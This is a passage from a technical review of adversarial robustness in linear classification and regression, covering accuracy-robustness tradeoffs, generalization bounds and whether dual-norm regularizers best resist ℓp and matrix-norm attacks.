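Tanner and colleagues found the same contrast in an experiment with α = 100 and two blocks holding 1% and 99% of the features. They set the defence matrix equal to the attack matrix and varied ε_t. When the largest eigenvalues of the attack belonged to directions orthogonal to the teacher, the robust error fell as ε_t increased, until no boundary error remained. They wrote that it falls as ε_t "decreases", but this contradicts the rest of the passage. When the leading eigenvector pointed along the teacher,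 a single value of ε_t minimised the robust error, and a practitioner would have to find it by cross-validation. The orthogonality held only on average, and the attack matrix included random noise to keep it invertible, so defending without losing accuracy does not seem to require perfect orthogonality.

In the special case where the data are isotropic and the attack is exactly parallel to the teacher (v is a multiple of w⋆), the large-sample formula returns the teacher's direction for every κ. Adversarial training then neither reduces accuracy nor improves robustness.

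### Regression with any covariance and any attack norm

In regression, robustness even to an attack shaped like the data can reduce accuracy, because it shrinks the predictions. In *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024) calculated this loss for Gaussian inputs with any covariance and any attack norm. The label is w⋆ᵀx plus noise of variance σ², without the factor 1/√d used for classification, and the attacker has a budget ε. They treat w⋆ and Σx as known, so their results describe the best that any linear rule could achieve on the population, rather than what training returns from a finite sample.

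The adversarial risk, the average squared error under the worst attack, is

s² + ε²‖w‖²_dual + 2√(2/π)·ε‖w‖_dual·s, with s² = σ² + (w − w⋆)ᵀΣx(w − w⋆).

This is the formula of Javanmard and colleagues, with the dual norm of w in place of its Euclidean norm and distances from the teacher weighted by the data covariance.

The product term makes the exact minimiser awkward to find. Dohmatob and Scetbon drop it and minimise

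(w − w⋆)ᵀΣx(w − w⋆) + ε²‖w‖²_dual.

Since 2ab never exceeds a² + b², the dropped term can add at most 80% to the others. The rule that minimises the simpler expression therefore has an adversarial risk at most 1.8 times the lowest possible. For an attack matrix Σa, it has the closed form

w = (Σx + ε²Σa)⁻¹Σxw⋆.

A classifier trained on plentiful data with a negligible regularizer has the same form, with κ in place of ε² and Σt in place of Σa. The two tasks therefore suppress the same directions. If Σa = bΣx, the rule is w⋆/(1 + bε²), which classifies inputs exactly as the teacher does but has a larger squared error.

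The factor of 1.8 is the tradeoff for this generality. It doesn't matter when risks differ by orders of magnitude, but most of the differences between defences in the classification experiments were far smaller than a factor of 1.8 and would be too small to detect at this precision.

### How close is the closed form to the exact optimum?

For Euclidean attacks the exact answer was already available. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, measured the error against the teacher's noiseless prediction and proved that the optimal rule is (Σx + λI)⁻¹Σxw⋆. This is the teacher after a ridge penalty, but λ is the solution of an equation that generally has to be solved numerically. They also found two thresholds. The teacher itself is exactly optimal up to

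ε₁ = √(2/π)·‖w⋆‖₂/√(w⋆ᵀΣx⁻¹w⋆),

and beyond a second threshold the best rule is to predict zero for every input. For Σx = I, the thresholds are about 0.80 and 1.25.

The table compares this optimum with the simpler choice λ = ε² when Σx = I and there is no label noise. Risks are in units of the signal variance, so predicting zero has a risk of 1.

| Budget ε | Exact optimum | Its risk | Rule with λ = ε² | Its risk |
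|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | w⋆ | 0.25 | 0.80 w⋆ | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 w⋆ | 0.90 | 0.50 w⋆ | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 w⋆ | 1.20 |

As the budget grows, the closed form changes smoothly, whereas the optimum stays at the teacher, then drops quickly to zero and remains there. The closed form's risk is never far from optimal, but at ε = 0.5 it gives up some accuracy when the best choice is to give up none.

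The teacher can be exactly optimal because the product term puts a kink in the risk at w⋆. Moving a small distance s from the teacher increases the risk by an amount proportional to εs and reduces it by an amount proportional to ε²s, so the increase is larger when the attack is weak. Label noise smooths out the kink. The error without an attack is then flat to first order around w⋆, but shrinking the weights still lowers the dual norm, so some shrinkage reduces the risk at any attack budget ε > 0.

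In the example with variances 5 and 0.2, teacher weights (1, 1) and noiseless labels, the teacher is the most robust regression rule for every ε up to 0.49, but it is not the most robust classifier for any ε > 0. Even a small gain in robustness therefore lowers the classifier's clean accuracy. A slight tilt of the weights misclassifies only inputs very close to the boundary, which the attacker would have flipped anyway, and makes all the others harder to flip. In regression, the same tilt adds error to almost every prediction.

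Robustness can also require more data. Without label noise, ordinary regression can recover w⋆ exactly from a finite sample. But between the two thresholds, the robust rule also depends on Σx, so error in estimating the covariance affects it. Xing and colleagues proved that, for general teachers and covariances, every method has a worst-case squared estimation error of at least order d/n. Their method estimates w⋆ and Σx with standard methods and then applies the ridge formula. They showed that its risk converges to the optimum when n is much larger than d, so the result does not cover the proportional limit.

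### The "free lunch" threshold

Dohmatob and Scetbon asked how much accuracy a designer must be willing to give up before robustness stops being a constraint. Let the relative error k of a rule be

k = √((w − w⋆)ᵀΣx(w − w⋆)/(w⋆ᵀΣxw⋆)),

so that k² is the extra squared error as a fraction of the signal variance. The teacher has k = 0 and predicting zero has k = 1. The free-lunch threshold is the relative error of the near-optimal rule with λ = ε². If the designer tolerates at least that much error, some rule within the tolerance has the lowest possible adversarial risk, up to a constant factor.

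For Σx = I, a Euclidean attack and ε = 0.5, the near-optimal rule is w⋆/1.25 = 0.8w⋆. The threshold equals this rule's relative error, 0.2, which means an extra squared error of 4% of the signal variance. In general, the threshold for isotropic data is ε²/(1 + ε²). For a stricter tolerance k, the same family of rules is used with a weaker penalty, λ = k/(1 − k).

The name overstates the theorem. Above the threshold, robustness requires no further loss of accuracy, but the threshold itself can be a substantial loss. A tolerance below the threshold also need not reduce robustness. In the same example without label noise, the teacher has zero relative error and a lower adversarial risk than 0.8w⋆. The threshold is more informative when accurate rules are much less robust than the most robust ones, which can happen when the variances differ widely.

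### When the variances follow a power law

Suppose the data's variance along the direction with the j-th largest variance is proportional to j^(−β), with β > 1, and the squared teacher weight on that direction is proportional to j^(−a). For Euclidean attacks and a very large number of features, Dohmatob and Scetbon found that whether robustness costs accuracy depends on whether a is above or below 1.

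If a > 1, the squared teacher weights have a finite sum, so a small attack can move the teacher's score only slightly. The teacher's adversarial risk is then within a constant factor of the lowest possible, so a model can be both accurate and robust.

If a < 1, the sum grows without limit as features are added, and so does the attacker's leverage over the teacher. A robust rule still exists, because the leverage comes from a long tail of directions with little variance and hence little signal. The near-optimal rule keeps most of the weight where the variance is well above ε² and suppresses the rest. With θ = (1 − a)/β and negligible label noise, the lowest adversarial risk is of order ε^(2(1−θ)), which goes to zero with the budget. For rules with relative error at most k, where k is below the free-lunch threshold, it is instead of order

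k² + ε²·k^(−2θ/(1−θ)),

which grows without limit as k shrinks. The threshold is of order ε^(1−θ). (The summary table in the paper prints its square, but the proof gives this value.)

Equal teacher weights, which Tanner and colleagues used in their power-law experiments, correspond to a = 0. With β = 1.5 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the best achievable risk is about 0.05 and the threshold is about 0.2. A rule with a relative error of 0.1 has a risk of about 1, roughly as bad as predicting zero. Its extra squared error, 1% of the signal variance, is too small here for the rule to be robust.

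Simulations with 10,000 features and β = 2 agreed with the theory. As the sample grew, the adversarial risk of ordinary least squares approached the teacher's. The teacher's risk was close to optimal for a > 1 but far from optimal for a ≤ 1, so in the latter case more data did not make ordinary least squares robust.

Dohmatob and Scetbon also estimated a for two image datasets from published measurements of kernel regression, a method that is linear in a very large set of derived features. They obtained 0.038 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 0.16 for FashionMNIST, and predicted an unavoidable trade-off for both. These predictions come from a rough calculation rather than from attacking a trained model. They also concern perturbations of the derived features, which an attacker may not be able to produce by changing pixels.

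### Sparse teachers and ℓ∞ attacks

The attack norm can create or remove a trade-off even when the data are isotropic. Dohmatob and Scetbon compare two quantities, how far the attacker can shift the teacher's score and how much that score varies naturally. They are equal at the budget

ε₀ = √(w⋆ᵀΣxw⋆)/‖w⋆‖_dual.

A problem is called well-conditioned if the ratio ‖Σxw⋆‖·‖w⋆‖_dual/(w⋆ᵀΣxw⋆), where the first norm is the attacker's, stays bounded as d grows. In such problems, the teacher is near-optimal below ε₀, the attack strength at which the attacker can move the score by a standard deviation, so robustness sacrifices almost no accuracy up to that point. Above ε₀, no linear rule does much better than predicting zero.

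Isotropic data with a sparse teacher, whose s non-zero weights are all equal, satisfy this condition for every ℓp attack. For a Euclidean attack, ε₀ is one standard deviation of a single feature, whatever s is. For an ℓ∞ attack, ε₀ is 1/√s standard deviations per feature, so a teacher that uses few features tolerates a much stronger attack. In one of the paper's simulations, the teacher used 20 of 400 features, so ε₀ was 0.22 standard deviations. If the attacker can move every feature by one standard deviation there, the teacher's adversarial risk without label noise is 20 times that of predicting zero.

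Unequal weights can break the condition. Suppose that Σx = I and that the teacher weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A small Euclidean attack does little damage because the squared weights have a finite sum, but the sum of the absolute weights grows without limit, so an ℓ∞ attack does more damage with each added feature. With a million features, the absolute weights add up to 14.4, and an attack of 0.07 standard deviations per feature shifts the teacher's score by 1, for a risk of 1. Keeping only the 20 largest weights loses 3% of the signal variance and lowers the risk to 0.20.

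The near-optimal rule for an ℓ∞ attack makes this cut automatically. For uncorrelated features with variances ψⱼ, it shrinks the magnitude of each teacher weight by ε²‖w‖₁/ψⱼ and sets any weight with a smaller magnitude than that to zero.

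## Why might the dual norm of the attack be the right regularizer?

A designer who knows the teacher weights and the data covariance can find a near-optimal robust regression rule by minimizing the clean error plus the squared dual norm of the weights. A practitioner with only a finite sample has a further problem, because a classifier can withstand attacks on its training examples and still fail against attacks on new ones. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a deep network that reached about 96% accuracy on attacked training images from CIFAR-10 but only 47% on attacked test images.

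This gap can be larger when training chooses from a wider set of classifiers, and a regularizer narrows that set. For linear classifiers, a standard upper bound on the gap depends on the largest dual norm among the allowed weights.

### Fitting coin flips

Suppose that someone replaces the training labels with coin flips bᵢ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. No classifier can predict them on new data, so any success on the sample is pure overfitting. The Rademacher complexity of a set of weight vectors is the best match that any member achieves, averaged over the coin flips:

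R = E[max over allowed w of (1/n)·Σᵢ bᵢwᵀxᵢ].

A set with a single member has zero complexity because its matches and mismatches cancel on average, while a set that can fit almost any pattern of flips has high complexity.

For robust errors, the attacked margin yᵢwᵀxᵢ − ε‖w‖_dual takes the place of the score wᵀxᵢ. Call the resulting complexity R_adv. With probability at least 95%, every w in the set then satisfies

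robust error ≤ share of training examples with attacked margin below 1 + 2R_adv + 4.1/√n.

The bound holds for all members of the set at once, so it applies to whichever one training returns. It assumes only that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

Penalizing r(w) during training has much the same effect as allowing only weights with r(w) ≤ W², where a larger λ corresponds to a smaller W. The choice of regularizer therefore determines the shape of the set of allowed weights.

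### A clean term and an attack term

Vilucchio and colleagues split R_adv into two parts. Let v be the average of the n coin flips. The quantity to maximise is

(1/n)·Σᵢ bᵢyᵢwᵀxᵢ − εv‖w‖_dual,

and the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the separate maxima. The first part gives the ordinary complexity R, since a coin flip multiplied by a label is still a coin flip. In the second part, if v is positive, the best choice is w = 0, which contributes nothing. If v is negative, the best choice is the member with the largest dual norm, D, which contributes ε|v|D. Each case occurs about half the time, and |v| is at most 1/√n on average, so

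R_adv ≤ R + ε·D/(2√n).

The clean term R does not involve the attacker. To bound it, Vilucchio and colleagues use a result from *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction* (Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari) for regularizers that curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. With the penalty wᵀΣww, R is at most W/√n times the largest value of √(xᵢᵀΣw⁻¹xᵢ) in the training set.

As ε grows, the attack term makes up a larger share of the bound. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore expect that regularizers that keep D small will narrow the gap between training and test errors under strong attacks.

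### Matching the penalty to the attack

A fair comparison of penalties has to give each one a set large enough to contain the teacher. For a penalty matrix Σw, the smallest such set contains all w with

wᵀΣww ≤ w⋆ᵀΣww⋆.

The teacher belongs to this set, so D is at least the teacher's dual norm, √(w⋆ᵀΣaw⋆). If Σw is a multiple of the attack matrix Σa, the set contains exactly the weights whose dual norm is no larger than the teacher's, so D reaches this minimum. Only penalty matrices proportional to Σa achieve this for every teacher, so Vilucchio and colleagues recommend them.

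The argument does not require the attack and penalty matrices to share eigenvectors. If they do, D equals W times the square root of the largest ratio Υⱼ/σⱼ, where Υⱼ and σⱼ are their respective eigenvalues. A penalty that is too weak along an exposed direction therefore increases D, even if it is strong everywhere else.

Suppose the attack matrix has eigenvalues 4 and 1, so the first feature is more exposed than the second, and the teacher weights are (1, 1).

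| Penalty entries | Weights in the set with the largest dual norm | D |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (Euclidean) | (1.41, 0) | 2.83 |
| 4, 1 (dual norm) | (1, 1), among others | 2.24 |
| 1, 4 (reversed) | (2.24, 0) | 4.47 |

The Euclidean penalty allows weights that rely entirely on the exposed feature, and the reversed penalty allows even larger ones. The dual-norm penalty excludes weights more exposed than the teacher.

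The effect of the penalty on D depends on the teacher. If the teacher uses only the first feature, with weights (1, 0), D is 2 for all three penalties. If it uses only the second feature, D is 2 for the Euclidean penalty, 1 for the dual norm and 4 for the reversed penalty. The dual norm therefore helps most when the teacher relies on features that are hard to attack.

### When the clean term points elsewhere

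The clean term can be smaller for another penalty. For quadratic penalties, a direct calculation allows the root mean square of √(xᵢᵀΣw⁻¹xᵢ) to replace its largest value. With many examples, the clean term is then at most 1/√n times

√(w⋆ᵀΣww⋆ · tr(ΣxΣw⁻¹)).

In the example with isotropic data of unit variance, this factor is 2 for the Euclidean penalty and 2.5 for the dual norm. With the attack term included, the bound on R_adv is (2 + 1.41ε)/√n for the Euclidean penalty and (2.5 + 1.12ε)/√n for the dual norm. The bound is smaller for the Euclidean penalty up to ε ≈ 1.7 and smaller for the dual norm beyond that.

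Vilucchio and colleagues do not calculate this switch, but it follows from their way of splitting the complexity. It is also more gradual than a comparison of two penalties suggests. Among penalties with entries (σ, 1), the bound is lowest where

(σ − 1)·√(σ + 1) = ε,

until σ reaches 4 at ε ≈ 6.7. At ε = 1.7, for instance, the best σ is about 2, and the exact dual norm is best only under much stronger attacks.

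The data covariance can remove the conflict. If the data variances are 16 and 1 instead, the clean factor is 5.8 for the Euclidean penalty and 5 for the dual norm, so the bound is lower for the dual norm at every ε. With shared eigenvectors, the clean term is smallest when σⱼ is proportional to √ψⱼ/|w⋆ⱼ|, where ψⱼ is the data variance. This formula does not include the attack matrix, so the same penalty minimizes both terms only for particular combinations of data, teacher and attack.

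### Where the factor √d comes from

The case for the dual norm began with ℓp attacks. Yin and colleagues studied ℓ∞ attacks, for which the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, and constrained the weights to ‖w‖_r ≤ W. If r = 2, the ℓ1 norm can be as large as W√d, which happens when the weights are spread evenly. The attack term then grows like √d, which is 28 for images of 784 pixels. If r = 1, the ℓ1 norm is at most W in any dimension.

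Yin and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the complexity with the same dependence on d, so a tighter proof could not remove the factor √d.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended both bounds to any ℓp attack. With p⋆ as the dual exponent, the largest dual norm in the set is

D = W·max(d^(1/p⋆ − 1/r), 1).

Their upper bound is at most about 2.4 times their lower bound. They recommend any r from 1 to p⋆, because all these choices avoid the dimension factor. Under an ℓ2 attack, for example, both ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties avoid it.

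Within this range, W is smallest for the dual norm, r = p⋆, because W must be at least ‖w⋆‖_r for the set to contain the teacher, and ‖w⋆‖_r falls as r increases. Values of r above p⋆ reduce W further, but the set then includes weights more exposed than the teacher, and D is at least as large as before. As with quadratic penalties, the dual norm makes the attack term as small as possible for every teacher.

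Yin and colleagues tested their theory by training linear classifiers on random samples of 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. A stronger ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap between training and test error under attack. They did not compare it with an ℓ2 penalty. A smaller gap also does not guarantee a lower test error, because a strong penalty can raise the training error.

A second experiment changed the number of pixels while keeping the Euclidean length of each image the same, and the gap grew with the dimension. It enlarged each image by replacing every pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. The attacker could still change each pixel by ε, so for a linear classifier the enlargement has the same effect as doubling the attack budget on the original images. This is how √d enters the theory, but it also means the experiment varied the attack's strength along with the dimension.

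### Sparse and dense teachers

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, pointed out that avoiding the dimension factor is not enough to determine which regularizer to choose, because W also depends on the norm. The table compares two teachers under an ℓ∞ attack, with 1,000 features and isotropic Gaussian data of unit variance. All entries are bounds or norms before division by √n. The ℓ1 penalty's clean factor includes √(2 log 2d) ≈ 3.9, from Awasthi and colleagues' bound for ℓ1-limited sets.

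| Teacher weights | Clean factor, ℓ1 | Clean factor, ℓ2 | D, ℓ1 | D, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal to 1, the rest zero | 39 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| All standard Gaussian | 3,110 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

For the sparse teacher, the ℓ1 penalty reduces the attack term tenfold and also gives the lower clean term. For the Gaussian teacher, it reduces the attack term by only about 20%, because the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian is 0.80, and it makes the clean term about three times as large. The ℓ1 bound is then lower only if the attacker can move every feature by about 21 standard deviations, which would defeat any classifier. The bounds therefore give no practical reason to choose ℓ1 for dense teachers.

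Sparse inputs also matter. Tsilivis and colleagues consider inputs with only k non-zero features.

- With a dense teacher, the attack terms for ℓ1 and ℓ2 are of the same order, but the clean term is much lower for ℓ2. The ℓ2 penalty therefore has the better bound despite the ℓ∞ attack.
- With a teacher that also has k non-zero weights, the two clean terms are similar, but the attack term grows like k for ℓ1 and like √(kd) for ℓ2. The attacker can change features that are always zero in the data, and the ℓ2 penalty allows small weights on all of them.

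In simulations, the bounds were too pessimistic about ℓ1. With a dense teacher and dense inputs, the bounds implied similar results for the two norms under attack. Tsilivis and colleagues instead found differences of more than 20 percentage points in the robust generalization gap when training data were scarce.

### What the bounds leave undecided

Vilucchio and colleagues present their bounds as qualitative guidance and warn that they may not be numerically tight. For isotropic data without noise or an attack, even the teacher's own weights, scaled to give the lowest bound, are guaranteed an error below the 50% of random guessing only when α, the number of training examples per feature, exceeds about 600. The choice of regularizer matters most when α is around 1 or less, where the bound guarantees nothing.

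The attack term also becomes relatively small in high dimension. If we expand the two-feature example into two equal blocks with d features in total, the clean factor grows like d but D grows only like √d. The bound then favours the dual norm over the Euclidean penalty only above ε ≈ 1.2√d, or about 38 for 1,000 features. In the proportional limit, ε stays fixed for such attacks, so the bound would never favour the dual norm in this example. Another argument would be needed to explain why the dual norm does better at realistic budgets, if it does.

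The attack may not even add complexity. Every example loses the same margin for a given w, so the attack term arises only because n coin flips rarely balance exactly. *Concave Certificates* (2026) proposes another measure of complexity, under which attacks on linear models "merely shift the entire loss class without inflating its complexity". Yin and colleagues note an earlier result that attacks also do not increase the VC dimension, an older measure based on how many points a set of classifiers can label in every possible way.

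When the attacker's reach varies from input to input, the loss of margin no longer depends on the weights alone. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies attacks whose matrix S(x) depends on the input, so the margin falls by a multiple of √(wᵀS(x)w). The complexity of this loss must be bounded separately.

Finally, an upper bound only limits how large an error can be, so the regularizer with the lower bound does not necessarily have the lower error. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls it "tempting" to infer from the norm in such bounds that low-norm functions are easy to learn and high-norm functions are hard. The bounds must also hold for every data distribution, including ones far less favourable than a Gaussian, so the exact errors are needed to rank regularizers on Gaussian data.

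## When is the dual norm in fact the best regularizer?

The exact equations can be used to rank regularizers, while the bounds that favour the dual norm are too loose for this. Vilucchio and colleagues solved these equations for many penalties, using the logistic loss and noiseless labels. In most comparisons they tuned the regularization strength λ separately for each penalty, so that a poor choice of λ would not distort the ranking. To check the main curves, they trained classifiers with 1,000 features on ten random datasets per setting.

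The dual norm gave the lowest robust error when the attack was strong and data were scarce. Under weaker attacks, a penalty closer to ridge did better. In many of the settings where the dual norm did best, however, the robust error was near or above the 50% that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

### ℓ∞ attacks with few examples

The dual norm of an ℓ∞ attack is the ℓ1 norm. Vilucchio and colleagues compared the penalties ‖w‖_r^r for r = 1, 2 and 3 against an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.2. In the theory's scaled units, this attacker can move each feature by ε/√d standard deviations, or about 0.006 for 1,000 features.

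With few examples per feature, the ℓ1 penalty had the lowest robust error. Its advantage came from the boundary error, which approached zero as α did for r = 1 but not for r = 2 or 3.

They also mapped the difference between ridge and ℓ1 for α from about 0.1 upwards and ε up to about 0.5. The ℓ1 penalty did better where ε was large and α small. The map's colour scale runs from 4 percentage points in favour of ridge to 10 points in favour of ℓ1, so choosing the wrong penalty can do more harm under strong attacks.

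### Why the boundary error vanishes only for ℓ1

A counting argument explains the ℓ1 result. When the features vary continuously, an ℓ1 penalty leaves at most n non-zero weights, one per training example. A vector with n non-zero entries has an ℓ1 norm of at most √n times its Euclidean length. The attacker's reach, in standard deviations of the score, is

(ε/√d)·‖ŵ‖₁/‖ŵ‖₂ ≤ ε√(n/d) = ε√α.

At ε = 0.2 and α = 0.01, the reach is at most 0.02, and the boundary error is below 1%.

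A ridge penalty spreads the weights over all the features. With very few examples, the learned weights are almost pure Gaussian noise, and ‖ŵ‖₁/(√d·‖ŵ‖₂) is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 however small α becomes. Adversarial training sets the smallest weights to zero, but its threshold is at most ε√α times the typical size of the noise, so this has little effect when α is small.

For other orders r above 1, each weight in the self-consistent equations is proportional to the noise raised to the power 1/(r − 1). This scaling determines the boundary error as α goes to zero, for any λ.

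| Order r | Reach divided by ε | Boundary error at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 7.3% |

So r = 1 is the only order at which the boundary error vanishes, but orders slightly above 1 have nearly the same benefit.

Vilucchio and colleagues explained the effect with a scaling argument, which assumes that each summary statistic is proportional to a power of α when α is small. The reach is then also proportional to a power of α, whose exponent is the exponent of P minus half the exponent of q, and the boundary error is about 0.4 times the reach. They fitted the exponents to numerical solutions with ε = 0.3 and λ = 0.001 rather than deriving them.

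| Order r | Exponent of m | Exponent of q | Exponent of P | Resulting exponent of the reach | Exponent of m/√q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The fits agree with the counting argument, which requires an exponent of at least 0.5 for ℓ1, and with the constant reach calculated for r = 2 and 3.

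In the last column, m/√q, which measures alignment with the teacher, shrinks much faster for ℓ1 than for the other two orders as data become scarce. The ℓ1 penalty therefore performs best by making the model less vulnerable to attack, even though the model learns less about the teacher.

The boundary errors in this regime are real failures of the classifier, because the attacker can cause them without changing the true label. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro show that, without label noise, restricting the attacker to perturbations that preserve the teacher's score is equivalent to reducing the budget from ε to a fraction of ε. For an ℓ2 attack, this fraction is the sine of the angle between ŵ and w⋆. At α = 0.1, it is about 0.97 for a strongly penalised ridge classifier, so the restricted attacker keeps almost the whole budget.

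In general, the fraction is the dual-norm distance from ŵ to the nearest multiple of w⋆, divided by the dual norm of ŵ. They recommend the dual norm as a penalty because it is an upper bound on this distance. They note that sparse classifiers can behave differently, because their exposure depends on their weights on features that the teacher doesn't use.

### Robust errors near 50%

A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong half the time, and no attack can raise its error. A method with a robust error above 50% under a given attack therefore does worse than this constant classifier, even if it beats another method.

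The largest differences on the map can arise without ℓ1 learning anything useful. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, a ridge classifier with a strong penalty has a robust error of about 57%. An ℓ1 penalty strong enough to leave a single non-zero weight reduces the attacker's reach to ε/√d, which is negligible, and gives a robust error of about 50%, some 7 points lower.

Ridge has no equivalent option, because a larger λ shrinks all of its weights but barely changes their relative sizes when α is small, and only the relative sizes affect the error. In this regime, a ridge classifier could have a higher error than a classifier that ignores the inputs.

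At α = 1 the comparisons are more informative, because the robust errors lie mostly between 25% and 45%.

### The best order changes gradually

At α = 1, Vilucchio and colleagues varied r from 1 to 3 under ℓ∞ attacks of different strengths, tuning λ for each r. The best r was about 2 for a very weak attack and fell smoothly to 1 as ε grew, so neither ridge nor ℓ1 was best at intermediate strengths.

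The linear loss g(t) = −t reproduces this movement and can be solved without iteration. It gives the same direction of ŵ as the logistic loss under a very strong penalty, because all the margins are then close to zero and the logistic loss has nearly the same slope for every example. The table gives robust errors for α = 1 and a teacher with Gaussian weights.

| ε | r = 1.25 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
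| 0 | 37.3% | 30.5% | 28.6% |
| 0.2 | 40.3% | 35.6% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 42.9% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| 0.6 | 45.0% | 44.0% | 45.8% |

Lowering r concentrates the weights on the features with the strongest signals. This limits how far an attack can shift the model's output but discards information about the teacher. Without an attack, only the lost information matters. Limiting the attack matters more as ε grows, so the best r falls. It falls more slowly here than with the logistic loss, probably because a tuned λ can keep more features at a given r near 1.

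Two further sweeps at α = 0.1 show that the best order moves towards the dual norm, not simply towards sparse weights. Under an ℓ3/2 attack, whose dual norm is ℓ3, the best order rose with ε from about 2 towards 3. The sweep stopped at r = 3, so it didn't test whether a higher order would be better. Under an ℓ2 attack, ridge matches the dual norm and is also the best penalty without an attack, so increasing ε gives no reason to change the order.

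Vilucchio and colleagues also repeated the ℓ∞ sweep at α = 0.1 with λ fixed at 0.0001. The best order still fell as ε grew, so the effect does not depend on tuning λ.

Without an attack, the best regularizer depends more on the distribution of the teacher weights than on that of the data, so Gaussian data are not enough reason to expect ridge to be best. Suppose that the data are isotropic, α = 1, and 1% of the teacher weights equal 10 while the rest are zero. With the linear loss, ridge has a clean error of 28.6%. Adding an ℓ1 penalty that sets to zero any weight whose signal is below three standard deviations of the noise reduces this to about 6%.

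This example also has a case where the dual norm is clearly not the best regularizer. Under an ℓ2 attack on isotropic data, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. The dual norm is ℓ2, but adding the ℓ1 penalty at ε = 0.2 lowers the robust error from 37% to about 17%.

### Which matrix did the experiments use?

For attacks with a matrix norm, the definition in Vilucchio and colleagues gives the dual norm √(wᵀΣδ⁻¹w), where Σδ is the perturbation matrix, but their theorem uses wᵀΣδw. This mismatch affects what the results mean.

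In the main experiment, the perturbation matrix Σδ has entries 1 and 2.5 on two equal blocks of features. Under the stated definition, the attacker can move the first block further, and the dual-norm penalty is Σδ⁻¹, with entries proportional to 2.5 and 1. Under the printed theorem, the attacker can move the second block further, and the dual-norm penalty is Σδ. The lowest reported robust error came from Σδ⁻¹, which supports the dual norm as the best regularizer under the stated definition but contradicts it under the printed theorem.

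The October 2024 version by Vilucchio and colleagues contains the same conflict, and the published paper doesn't link to its code. The documents therefore don't show which attack the researchers simulated, but a calculation can show which result is possible.

In this example, the loss is linear, the data are isotropic, the teacher is Gaussian and ε = 0.2. The attack matrix Σa, in this report's usual convention, has entries proportional to 2.5 and 1, scaled to average 1.

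| α | Penalty 2.5, 1 (dual norm) | Penalty 1, 1 (Euclidean) | Penalty 1, 2.5 (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.3% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| 0.2 | 46.7% | 47.1% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 36.8% | 39.2% |

The reversed penalty is the worst in every row. The two blocks are alike in the data and the teacher, so penalising either one more heavily reduces alignment by about the same amount. But only a heavier penalty on the exposed block also reduces the attacker's reach.

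The penalty that performed best in the experiment must therefore have been the one that penalised the exposed block more. Either the simulations followed the stated definition and the theorem has the wrong matrix, or they followed the theorem and the curve labels are swapped, but the dual norm performed best in both cases.

### How strongly to penalise exposed features

Vilucchio and colleagues compared the three penalties at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with λ tuned. The dual norm had the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with ε. But most of the errors were between 45% and 60%, so in much of the comparison, always giving the same answer would again do as well or better.

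In a second experiment, the perturbation matrix had entries 1 and 5, with ε = 0.1 and λ fixed at 0.001. The penalty's entries ranged from (1, 5) through (1, 1) to (5, 1), and the robust error fell as they approached the dual norm, (5, 1). The sweep ended there, so it did not test whether a stronger penalty on the exposed block would help.

The formula for the robust error indicates when it would. If α and ε are both small, then

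robust error ≈ 1/2 + reach/√(2π) − c/π,

where c is the correlation between the learned score and the teacher's. The robust error is below 50% only if c divided by the reach is more than √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. Using the summary statistics,

c/reach = m/(ε√(ρA)).

The variance q of the learned score no longer appears, leaving only the ratio m/√A, where m is the alignment and √A is the dual norm of ŵ up to a constant factor. For isotropic data and a Gaussian teacher, a dual-norm penalty maximizes this ratio. It therefore gives a classifier the best chance of beating a constant prediction, and is exactly optimal at the break-even point, where the lowest achievable robust error is 50%.

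The best penalty lies between the Euclidean norm and the dual norm when there is more data or the attack is weaker. With less data or a stronger attack, the best penalty is more extreme than the dual norm, but every classifier of this kind then has a robust error above 50%.

For the attack with entries 2.5 and 1, the break-even point is α ≈ 2ε², and the dual norm beats the Euclidean penalty up to α ≈ 11ε². At ε = 0.2, the dual norm is therefore useful and better than the Euclidean penalty for α between about 0.08 and 0.43. Its advantage in this range is small, as the row for α = 0.2 shows.

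In the experiment with entries 1 and 5, the break-even point is α ≈ 0.014. At α = 0.1, the calculation predicts a robust error of 46.0% for the dual norm and 45.7% for a milder penalty with entries (2, 1). This difference of 0.3 percentage points would be hard to see in the published curves.

The same reasoning fits the ℓ3/2 attack, where the best order also approached that of the dual norm as the robust errors rose towards 50%.

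### Handwritten digits

Vilucchio and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST. They scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1 and used ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 1 and ε = 2. The ℓ1 penalty gave the best results at both attack strengths, which they describe as consistent with the theory even though the images are not Gaussian.

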